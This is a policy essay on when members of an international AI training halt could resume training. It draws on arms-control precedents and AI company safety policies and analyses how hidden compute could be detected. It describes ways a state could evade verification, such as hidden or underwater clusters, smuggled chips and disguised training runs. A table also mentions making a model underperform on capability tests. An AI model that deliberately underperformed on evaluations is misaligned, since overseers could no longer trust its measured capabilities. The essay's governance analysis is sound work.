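Governments may disagree about whether a test has taken place. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of a secret explosive test in June 2020, which China denied. The organization that runs the international monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with such a test. But the network is designed to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, so it could miss a smaller one. If "an equal basis" permits the United States to match tests that only its own intelligence agencies claim to have found,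 other countries have no way to check whether the condition has been met.

An AI halt would face this problem near its training ceiling, where small violations would be hardest to prove. A trigger set well above that ceiling would allow some cheating but make such disputes less likely.

### Tanks and missiles in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and the Warsaw Pact countries signed in November 1990, limited tanks, armored vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Article XIX(2) contains the usual supreme-interests clause and requires 150 days' notice. Article XIX(3) also lets a member leave if another member increases its holdings of these weapons not covered by the treaty's limits "in such proportions as to pose an obvious threat to the balance of forces" in the area.

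The paragraph addressed a real danger, since the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply, before the treaty was signed. But it allowed a state to leave over a numerical build-up and set no threshold for how large the build-up had to be. It also covered only build-ups by members, so it would not have helped against an outsider. It added little to a state's legal rights, because a government that saw an obvious threat could already leave under the preceding paragraph.

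Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in December 2007, although the treaty has no procedure for suspension. It cited a broader set of "extraordinary circumstances": NATO's enlargement, planned American bases in Bulgaria and Romania, and NATO members' refusal to ratify an updated version of the treaty. Russia therefore did not have to show the kind of increase in weapons that Article XIX(3) describes. NATO members kept supplying Russia with data until 2011, hoping it would return. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty themselves.

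NATO lost little by waiting, because Russia could not use the data to win a war quickly. In an AI halt, members that held back for four years after a major member stopped complying could lose much more.

Russia set a more specific condition for deploying missiles. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The United States left it in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Putin replied that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there.

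NATO dismissed the offer because it believed the Russian missiles were already in place. Russia denied that their range broke the treaty and in 2020 proposed mutual inspections, which never took place. The offer was clear about what the United States must not do, but a promise of continued restraint has little value to a rival that thinks the restraint has already ended.

In April 2024 the United States sent a launcher for missiles of this range to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. That July it announced plans to station similar weapons in Germany from 2026. Both moves were public, so Russia had good evidence of them. On 4 August 2025 its Foreign Ministry said that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared and that Russia no longer considered itself bound by it. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, the earlier web version of the MIRI draft's withdrawal clause, describes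 this as a decision to stop abiding by the INF Treaty, but that treaty had ended six years earlier.

Putin had tied the promise to particular regions, so Russia could have responded in Asia to a launcher in the Philippines and held back in Europe until American missiles arrived there. Instead, it gave up the whole moratorium in August 2025. Russia had already fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. It wanted to deploy the missile, and the American launchers gave it a reason to do so.

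### The AI companies' conditions

Two AI companies have safety rules that take their rivals' conduct into account. Each company's rules bind only that company, which can change them at any time, but they cover the same technology as a halt would.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two levels of danger, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" the release. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

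OpenAI's provision is in some respects better drafted than Article 25 of the 1936 naval treaty. OpenAI may respond only in the area where the rival's system is dangerous, and it may not go as far as the rival has. Outsiders can also examine a rival's safeguards more easily than a foreign shipyard, at least when the rival has released the model to the public.

But OpenAI decides for itself whether each requirement has been met. It also has a commercial interest in deciding that its own contribution to the risk is small, and any single developer can usually claim that. If every company adopted the same rule, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one, and the total risk could rise a great deal even if each company thought it had added little. The framework has no rule for restoring the old safeguards if the rival improves its own.

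Anthropic has weakened its equivalent condition in stages. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development threatening imminent catastrophe. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection.

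Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would delay development if it judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant and believed it had a significant lead over other developers. It no longer promised to stop without such a lead. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer paused while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

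A trigger usually ends restraint only after someone else acts, as in the naval treaties, whose members held back until an outsider built a ship over the limit. Under Anthropic's policy, a close competitor is enough to remove the duty to pause, even if that competitor has done nothing dangerous. The condition is also hard to check, because a company's lead depends partly on models its rivals have not released. Since the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, the duty to pause might seldom apply.

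Anthropic can still choose to hold back, as it did when it delayed pretraining its next model while competitors were close behind. Eisenhower made a similar choice when he continued his suspension of nuclear tests after the Soviet tests of November 1958.

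## Whether a rival's training could be verified in time

A resumption trigger based on a rival's training works only if members learn of the training soon enough to respond and are sure enough of it to risk ending the halt. These needs conflict because the earliest signs of a training project are usually the most ambiguous.

### What a trigger could measure

Drafters could tie the trigger to a data center under construction, to the chips a rival has acquired, to training above a FLOP limit, or to what a finished model can do.

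| Measure | What members could see | When | How a rival could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data center under construction | Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines in satellite images | Months before training | Use an existing building or build underground |
| Chips acquired | Sales records, shipments, gaps in chip registers | Weeks or months before training | Smuggle chips, or claim a permitted use |
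| Training above a FLOP limit | Very little from outside the building | During the run or after it | Train at a hidden site, or disguise training as inference |
| Tested capability | The model's performance, if testers can get access | After training | Keep the model secret, or make it underperform |

Data center construction is the easiest sign to see. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so it needs substations and a large cooling plant. But satellite images can't show what a building is for. A non-member could say it planned to run existing models for paying customers, whether or not that was true. Construction is also a poor warning sign for members of a halt like MIRI's, because they would keep their existing data centers and wouldn't need to build new ones.

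A chip purchase is stronger evidence, though the same chips can run permitted models. Chips are hard to track mainly because there are so many of them. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI traced to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be only 0.5 percent of the total, so a census that missed 1 percent of chips could overlook two such clusters. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025.

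A FLOP limit is precise, but nobody outside a data center can count the operations performed inside it. Chips exchange huge amounts of data while training a model, but this traffic stays within the building, and the operator can disconnect the site from the internet. Outsiders would have to estimate the total from the number of chips, their running time and their efficiency. From this they could work out the largest training run the site could have completed, but not whether it had trained anything.

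Tested capability is closest to the danger members care about, and better algorithms don't make it obsolete. Finke suggests restricting systems that can copy themselves, do a large share of today's mental work, or carry out cyberattacks without human help, but he notes that nobody has defined capability levels that would be hard to game. Testing also requires access to the model. Anyone can test a model that a non-member has released, but not one that it keeps on a military server, and in either case testing can only begin once the model exists.

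### Why a fixed FLOP limit permits more each year

The MIRI draft's estimate of a threefold gain from better algorithms each year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over five years, the difference between the two ends of that interval becomes enormous:

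| Time for the required computation to halve | Reduction each year | What a 10^24 FLOP run would be worth after five years, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |

For comparison, 100,000 H100s working at the rate the MIRI draft assumes would perform 1 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in four to six months. Fithian thinks GPT-6 Astra trained for about that long on more than 100,000 chips. After five years, a run at the draft's ceiling would still be far behind today's frontier at the slow end of the interval, but ahead of it at the fast end.

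The study used models from 2012 to 2023, so its estimate may not describe current research, let alone research restricted by a halt. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction in the computation required, equal to about two years of average progress. Scher and colleagues worry that another such jump could come with little warning.

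Drafters could lower the trigger's threshold each year to keep pace. The MIRI draft provides for tests of models trained under supervision with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and these tests would help drafters choose the rate. But a lower threshold is harder to enforce, because smaller and less visible clusters could reach it.

Setting the threshold well above the training ceiling would reduce false alarms and avoid disputes over small violations, but it would also shorten the warning time. *AI Breakout Time* argues that the higher a pause is set, the less time a violator needs to reach dangerous capabilities, because stronger existing models help researchers build the next ones faster.

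### How fast a run could cross the limit

The MIRI draft estimates that 16 H100s need about a week (7.3 days) to reach 10^22 FLOP, assuming the chips use 8-bit numbers (a fast, low-precision format) and run at half their maximum speed. Scher and colleagues call this realistic but optimistic. At the same speed per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in under two minutes and the draft's ceiling of 10^24 in about three hours.

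| Cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Chance of detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 3.2 years | Poor |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 117 days | Good, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Very good, though a hidden site is possible |

The MIRI draft's procedures are quick by diplomatic standards. A member that suspects another of a violation can demand an explanation. The accused must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and provide the explanation within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the accused must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The draft sets no deadline for the Council to decide on an inspection.

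Even if the Council decided at once, the process could take six days, during which 100,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 50 times the ceiling. Only a cluster of fewer than about 2,000 H100s would still be below the ceiling after six days, and satellites would probably miss one that small. A member with credible information could request an inspection without first seeking an explanation, but even in a single day 100,000 chips could perform eight times the ceiling.

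Dozens of existing models have crossed 10^24 FLOP, so crossing it is not a disaster in itself. A run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra would give members more time, because 100,000 H100s would need about four months to reach 10^27 FLOP. Eichengreen and colleagues, in the article Mint carried, add that a cheater training well beyond the current frontier would have to convince the world throughout the run that its chips were running ordinary AI services.

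Suppose a non-member begins building a site for 100,000 H100s on 1 January and finishes in four months, matching the fastest completed construction that Finke cites. It starts training on 1 May, passes 10^24 FLOP the same day and reaches 10^26 on 12 May. A trigger tied to construction could give members up to four months to prepare, but in January their only evidence would be a building site. A trigger tied to a finished run of 10^26 FLOP would give them no time to prepare, because the non-member would already have the model, and members might not learn of it for weeks or months.

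A better measure for such a case would be an unmonitored cluster above a stated size, such as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Members could invoke the trigger once the chips were in place, whether or not training had begun. Inspectors could also confirm a cluster more easily than a training run. An operator can delete the record of a training run in minutes but would struggle to remove 10,000 chips in the day before inspectors arrive, especially since the MIRI draft lets officials watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Scher and colleagues point out that anyone inside a data center can tell immediately what it is.

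Members with declared data centers need a different test. If one of them expelled its inspectors, the others would know within minutes, but a large cluster could exceed the ceiling within hours. The trigger would therefore have to apply when monitoring is lost, without requiring proof of training. The agreement should state this explicitly so that members do not have to infer guilt from silence, as the naval powers did when Japan refused to disclose its battleships. It should also allow for accidents, because a few hours without cameras could conceal a forbidden run but could equally result from a power cut.

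### How small a hidden cluster could be found

Analysts can already find large data centers that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, using permits, company documents and satellite images, and located data centers containing 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test of researcher Joshua Clymer's software for recognizing data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four smaller ones.

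Larger sites are easier to spot mainly because of their cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but typically needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which are unusual on a building that size. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive outward features.

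*How to Catch a GPU* warns that its 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about smaller clusters. They would have members register every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of the agreement, above 1,000 by the tenth day and above 100 by the hundredth. Nobody has tried this schedule. It also relies on each government to search its own territory with sales records, interviews and police powers, which would help little if that government were cheating.

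Power use provides some independent evidence, but it doesn't show whether a site is running AI. A constant load of 10 megawatts could come from a paper mill, a chemical plant or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the U.S. Energy Information Administration has identified. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to aluminum smelters to check that nobody had turned one into a data center. A government could also generate power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough to run 100,000 H100 chips.

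*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Seismic sensors might reveal underground machinery, but they have to be near the site, so they are more useful for checking a suspected location than for searching a whole country.

A rival might hide a training cluster on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider a cluster of 100,000 H100s there, which they expect to need 150 to 200 megawatts. Undersea cables could supply the power, and seawater would cool the chips. Satellites would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water.

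Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour, and technicians would have to raise the sealed capsules to fix any of them. A state could install many spare parts and connections instead, but that would be very expensive and take a lot of time.

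Building the site would also attract attention. Only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, and those are probably the countries that could make the capsules. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would more likely hide a cluster underground or in a disguised factory. Their analysis also suggests that members should watch for hidden sites mainly during construction, since a finished site may produce very few detectable signs.

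Whistleblowers might reveal training that satellites can't detect. The MIRI draft would void any contract that stopped employees from reporting violations, and would offer them and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that whistleblowing, and records tracing each chip from factory to data center, could work even if a cheater spread its training across many small clusters. Satellite searches and inspections would be much less effective in that case.

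But no one can predict when a whistleblower will come forward. The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14 years by then. A trigger that depended on a similar defector might be activated far too late.

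### Checking what known chips are doing

At declared data centers, members know where the chips are but need to know whether the chips are training a forbidden model or only running permitted ones. The simplest methods already work in other fields. The IAEA monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and inspectors could confirm that a cluster had been switched off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests checking a data center's design, as the IAEA does for nuclear facilities, to make sure it has no hidden rooms full of chips.

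Verification is harder for chips that remain in use. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so members could require slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it produces the same results. Researchers have described these methods in some detail, but nobody has tested them against a government trying to get around them.

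*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a forum post on verifying inference, shows how demanding the standard would be. Its author would be confident that such checks slowed training substantially only if they did at least one of the following:

- prove how the chips had used more than 95 percent of their computation or memory;
- wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a training run could not build up;
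- recompute the outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01 percent of the data leaving the chips could carry hidden information.

The author knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels.

Mechanisms built into the chips are also not ready yet. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that versions able to resist secret tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready within months. A year after that estimate, they had seen no significant progress. They hope to add such mechanisms to existing chips within a further one to two years. In 2026 the Institute for Progress was still recommending that the United States build prototypes, test equipment and a first fully verifiable data center. It also recommended that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other country's help.

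Until these tools exist, the dependable choices are to keep inspectors on site or switch the chips off. The MIRI draft requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. That would make monitoring much more reliable but end some of the AI services the draft is meant to preserve.

### False alarms and missed violations

Suppose members have a 2 percent chance each month of wrongly deciding that a rival has met the trigger, and that any such mistake ends the halt. The halt would last 50 months on average and have about a 9 percent chance of lasting ten years. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years, it would need a risk below 0.09 percent a month, or about one false alarm every 95 years.

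False alarms would be hard to keep that rare, because almost all the sites members examined would be innocent. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. If analysts examined 1,000 such sites and wrongly suspected 1 percent, they would have ten false leads. Inspectors could visit them all, since the MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. But there are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, where the same error rate would produce 100 to 300 false leads. Clymer's perfect score above 10 megawatts reflects only the data centers his software found, not any other buildings it may have mistaken for them.

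Even good evidence can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. For example, a rival might have a secret project in 1 percent of months. If the evidence triggers an alarm in 90 percent of those months and in 2 percent of the others, 10,000 months would produce 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so more than two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

If members also required a second, independent source with the same error rates, only about 4 false alarms would remain. That is 0.04 percent a month, low enough for a halt to last decades. But members would catch 81 of the 100 real projects instead of 90, and would have to wait for the second source each time. Demanding near-certain proof would make them miss more projects and wait longer, and a longer response lag makes cheating more attractive. If confirmation took two months, a rival with 100,000 H100s could perform about 5 ×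 10^26 FLOP in that time.

The second source also has to be independent of the first. The same cryptocurrency mine might look like a training site in both satellite images and electricity records, and two intelligence agencies might unknowingly rely on the same informant. In either case, the second source would make members much more confident while adding little evidence.

Drafters could reduce the conflict by allowing inspections on weak evidence but requiring strong evidence before members resume training. A suspicious building site would then lead to a visit in January, while members still had months to respond. This would work best against members, which must admit inspectors, because a non-member could refuse.

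### The incentive to exaggerate

These calculations cover only accidental errors, but a government that wanted to resume training would have a reason to misrepresent a rival's activity. It could present an ordinary data center as a secret training site, or describe a small violation as a large one. It could also refuse to show its evidence, saying that this would expose its sources, which would sometimes be true.

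Intelligence agencies can overstate a threat without lying. In June 1961, American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, put the number higher. By September, new satellite photographs had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25. An agency that expects more blame for missing a rival's project than for reporting one that doesn't exist will also tend to overestimate what the rival is doing.

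The American case for invading Iraq in 2003 is closer to what members of a halt might face, because it relied partly on equipment with two possible uses. Most American agencies concluded that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, but experts at the Department of Energy thought they were for ordinary rockets. International inspectors agreed with the Energy Department and told the Security Council on 7 March that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. The invasion began less than two weeks later. If a rival had chips that can both train and run models, a government could likewise choose the more alarming explanation.

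Some members would have the opposite incentive. A government might dismiss good evidence to avoid a new race or protect its trade with the accused. Members could limit both kinds of bias by requiring every accusation to name a site and the approximate number of chips there. Satellite operators and inspectors from other countries could then check the accusation, even if the original intelligence stayed secret. An accusation that named no site could still start an investigation, but it would be a poor reason to let anyone resume training.

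## Who decides that a trigger is met, and what resumption allows

Even with strong evidence of a rival's training, members remain bound by the halt until someone with the authority to decide accepts that evidence. Drafters could let each member decide for itself, require a council vote, or have a technical body make findings that take effect unless a council blocks them. The hardest test for any of these rules is an accusation against the United States or China, because either country could use its position to protect itself.

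### Accusing a powerful member

If each member decides for itself whether a trigger is met, as under the escalator clauses of the 1930s, the accused member can't block the decision. But a powerful member could release itself from the halt by making a false accusation. If the United States accused China of hiding a cluster and began training the next day, China could cite the American training run as its own trigger, even though nobody had proved the accusation.

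The council vote in the MIRI draft would not reliably prevent this, because it protects the two countries that most need checking. Under Article III, the United States and China are the Executive Council's only initial members, and Article X requires consensus for a challenge inspection. If the United States asked to inspect a site in China, China could vote no, because the draft has no rule that the accused state must abstain. China could also reject the inspectors, since the inspected state must approve them, although the Technical Body would keep lists of approved inspectors ready.

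The two countries' own verification would partly compensate for this. Each would probably know a lot about the other's chips, but could turn that knowledge into an official finding only with the other's consent.

Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the opposite default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The rule is largely untested because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

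Excluding the accused would not help a council of two, because the accuser would then have the only vote. With seven members, five could still vote after the accuser and the accused stood aside, and four of the five could decide. The MIRI draft allows the Council to grow. Finke similarly suggests that the agreement of a designated group of members would be enough to relax a halt. But Washington and Beijing might well refuse to let four other governments decide whether one of them had ended the halt.

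A technical body could decide faster whether a trigger is met and would have less to gain from the outcome. The MIRI draft already lets the Director-General change the FLOP limits for thirty days in an emergency. The article does not restrict this power to lowering the limits, so a Director-General could in principle raise them after a rival's breakout. In thirty days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so even a temporary increase could allow a model to be trained with far more compute than the normal limit.

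An accused Council member could end the increase after thirty days by withholding approval. It might also claim the right to end the increase sooner, since each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. The Council's members also fund the Technical Body and choose its head. A technical finding would therefore be secure against a powerful member only if several governments had to agree to overturn it.

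### The reversed vote on Iran

The UN Security Council has used a rule that prevents a veto from protecting the accused. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Security Council Resolution 2231, reprinted in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), provided for the end of UN sanctions on Iran and for their possible return, a process called snapback:

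- Any state in the deal could notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
- The Council then had thirty days to vote on a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
- If the Council did not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions returned at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.
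- The state that gave notice could stop the process by reporting that the issue had been resolved.

Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution imposing sanctions. Under the reversed rule, a veto could only block a resolution to keep sanctions lifted. A permanent member of the Council that belonged to the deal could therefore give notice, veto that resolution and restore the sanctions by itself. For those countries the trigger was close to self-judging, with a month's delay for negotiation.

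If a halt agreement copied this rule for a two-member council, either the United States or China could release itself in the same way. The reversed vote would therefore need the Chemical Weapons Convention's other protections, which require a large majority to block and give neither the accuser nor the accused a vote.

Resolution 2231 also relied on technical findings. It ended the UN sanctions in January 2016, without a further vote, as soon as the IAEA reported that Iran had completed a list of agreed steps. That precedent is encouraging, but Iran wanted the finding and had good reason to help the inspectors make it, while a state accused of secret training would want to keep inspectors from confirming the accusation.

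Another provision covered nuclear-related trade with Iran. Recommendations from the deal's Joint Commission, which represented the participating governments, took effect unless the Security Council rejected them within five working days. Any permanent member could veto a rejection, so one country could ensure that a recommendation took effect. The MIRI draft instead allows one Council member to defeat a technical decision.

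The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that it still could because the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but most governments ignored the declaration, and the next administration withdrew it. A halt agreement should therefore specify whether a state that has left, or has given notice of leaving, can still invoke a trigger.

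### The snapback of 2025 and the dispute over it

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025). They offered to extend the existing arrangement if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favor and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

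A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. Both proposals fell well short of the nine votes required, so nobody needed a veto. The reversed rule still mattered, because Russia and China would surely have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore the sanctions.

Russia told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", and Iran called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). Russia argued that the three European governments had themselves violated the deal, while China blamed the American withdrawal. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notice from a participant.

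The British reading fits the text better. The resolution encourages governments to use the deal's dispute procedure, but it does not require the accuser to use that procedure, or to be in compliance itself, before giving notice. Even so, Russia and China maintain that all the UN measures ended permanently when the resolution reached its ten-year limit on 18 October 2025.

Opposition from Russia and China has since weakened enforcement. On 10 September 2026, a day after the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, the two countries opposed an effort to revive the sanctions committee (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later they vetoed an American draft that would have renewed a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, and again denied that the sanctions were in force (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for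 independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

The UN panel meant to monitor sanctions on Iran had never started work. Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for it, and the sanctions committee had no chair and could do nothing, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) suggests a possible substitute: a monitoring team outside the Security Council, like the one several governments set up after Russia ended UN monitoring of the North Korean sanctions.

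A resumption trigger would be easier to carry out than sanctions, because sanctions need many governments to enforce them, while a member released from its training limit can act alone. But inspections during the resumption, and any return to the halt, would still need working institutions. Drafters should therefore arrange for inspectors to stay in office and be funded until the Council agrees on replacements.

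The accused member might also respond by no longer restraining itself. Iran warned in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal. A member accused of a small training violation could make the same threat, which would give the others a reason to delay acting even when they had good evidence.

### A member's breach and a non-member's build-up

If a member trains above the limit, the others can demand inspections, cut off its chip supply or suspend their duties toward it before they need to resume training themselves. The MIRI draft would also let the Executive Council require more monitoring or make the violator give up hardware. The first aim should be to restore compliance, especially if the violation was small.

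If those remedies fail, the release should exclude the violator. A trigger that raised the limit for every member would make the violator's next training run legal. A state could then escape the agreement's restrictions by violating them, and still keep the benefits of membership.

A non-member that builds a large data center does not violate the agreement, and members have no treaty right to inspect the data center. Members can offer the country access to chips and AI services in return for joining or accepting inspectors, and can restrict its imports if it refuses. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to win over nearly all other countries in this way. A trigger for non-members should therefore apply only after the country has had a short time to accept monitoring.

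Drafters would also have to guard against collusion. A member that wanted to resume training could quietly help a friendly non-member build a data center, then cite it as the reason to resume. The agreement could deny the right to train under the trigger to any member that supplied the site. That would remove the incentive, at least if the other members could trace the chips.

### How much resumption should permit

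Under a full release, the limits on training would end once the trigger was met. A member could then respond to a small violation with the largest training run it could manage, and the other members might soon fear that member more than the original violator.

A cap at the rival's verified level would keep the response closer to the threat. Members could base it on the largest run the site could have completed, though they might underestimate their rival, as the naval powers did in 1938. The cap would also fall short of Finke's aim of keeping members ahead of a non-member.

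The cap also needs an upper limit that applies whatever the rival does, perhaps near the scale of models that already exist. If the rival goes beyond that limit, members would have to rely on sanctions or, under the MIRI draft, protective actions.

Members could train separately or run one project together. Separate projects would be quicker to start and let each government control its own model, but each additional project would add its own risks. A joint project would produce a single model under shared supervision. Finke thinks a global project could balance development and safety research better than competing companies can, but he warns that it would need cooperation that may be unprecedented and could become powerful relative to any one member.

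The United States and China could hardly set up such a project in the weeks after a violation, so they would have to choose its site, staff and rules in advance and agree on who would hold the finished model. If that proved too difficult, they could limit the number of separate runs and let inspectors from other members watch each one.

Permission to resume should expire. Otherwise, members that benefit from training can keep going by blocking a decision to stop. If permission lapses after a few months unless the Technical Body makes a new finding, deadlock restores the halt. The agreement also needs a rule for unfinished runs, and it would be safer to require them all to stop when permission expires. Resolution 2231 protected existing business contracts from the return of sanctions, but similar protection for training runs would encourage members to start their largest runs just before the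 deadline.

When a resumption expires, members will still have the models they trained during it. The agreement could treat these models as the MIRI draft treats models that predate it, letting members use them but limiting further training to 10^23 FLOP. Members would still have more capable systems than before, so each resumption would shorten the warning time in later halts.

Inspections must continue throughout, since nobody could enforce a cap without them. Wagman points out that putting independent evaluators inside AI companies doesn't settle whether a rival government is complying. The inspectors would have to include people the rival governments trusted.

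### Four or twelve months' notice of withdrawal

Finke's four-month notice period protects a member that needs to leave because of an outside threat. If the notice period were twelve months, a rival that finished a site for 100,000 H100s in four months could train for eight months before the member was free to respond. In that time, the rival could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

The twelve-month notice period in the MIRI draft protects the members that stay, partly by giving them time to check that the departing state has removed or disabled its chips. A shorter period would do little for a state that obeyed the draft, because that state would still have to give up its large clusters before leaving.

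Without the MIRI draft's duty to disarm, a four-month notice period would also help a member that wanted to leave to gain an advantage, because the others would have little time to find out why it was leaving or persuade it to stay.

A resumption trigger would make a long notice period for withdrawal easier to accept. A member facing a rival outside the agreement could use the trigger to respond within weeks, without withdrawing. Twelve months' notice would then apply mainly to states that wanted to leave for other reasons, and in those cases the remaining members have the strongest claim to a long warning.

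### An illustrative clause

The following clause is illustrative and covers only non-members. It assumes a Council of seven and a Technical Body whose findings no single member can veto.

> 1. A member may report a non-member's site that holds, or will be able to hold, more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the non-member refuses monitoring.
> 2. Within 14 days, the Technical Body decides whether the report is correct, using at least two independent sources. It estimates how many chips are in place.
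> 3. If the site is still under construction, members may prepare for training but not begin it.
> 4. If more than 10,000 H100-equivalents are in place, the finding takes effect after seven days unless three-quarters of the voting Council members reject it. The reporting member and any member that supplied the site may not vote.
> 5. Each Council member may then conduct one training run in a declared facility. The run may not exceed 10^27 FLOP or the largest run that the site could have completed by the date the finding took effect, whichever is lower. A member that supplied the site may not train under this clause.
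> 6. Permission ends after 90 days, or earlier if inspectors confirm that the site is switched off or under monitoring. Unfinished runs must stop. Renewal requires a new finding.
> 7. Inspections and all other limits remain in force throughout.

The clause's 10^27 FLOP ceiling is close to the estimated size of GPT-6 Astra's training run. Members outside the Council might resent having no right to train, but allowing forty separate runs would be much more dangerous.

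### A non-member builds a gigawatt-scale site

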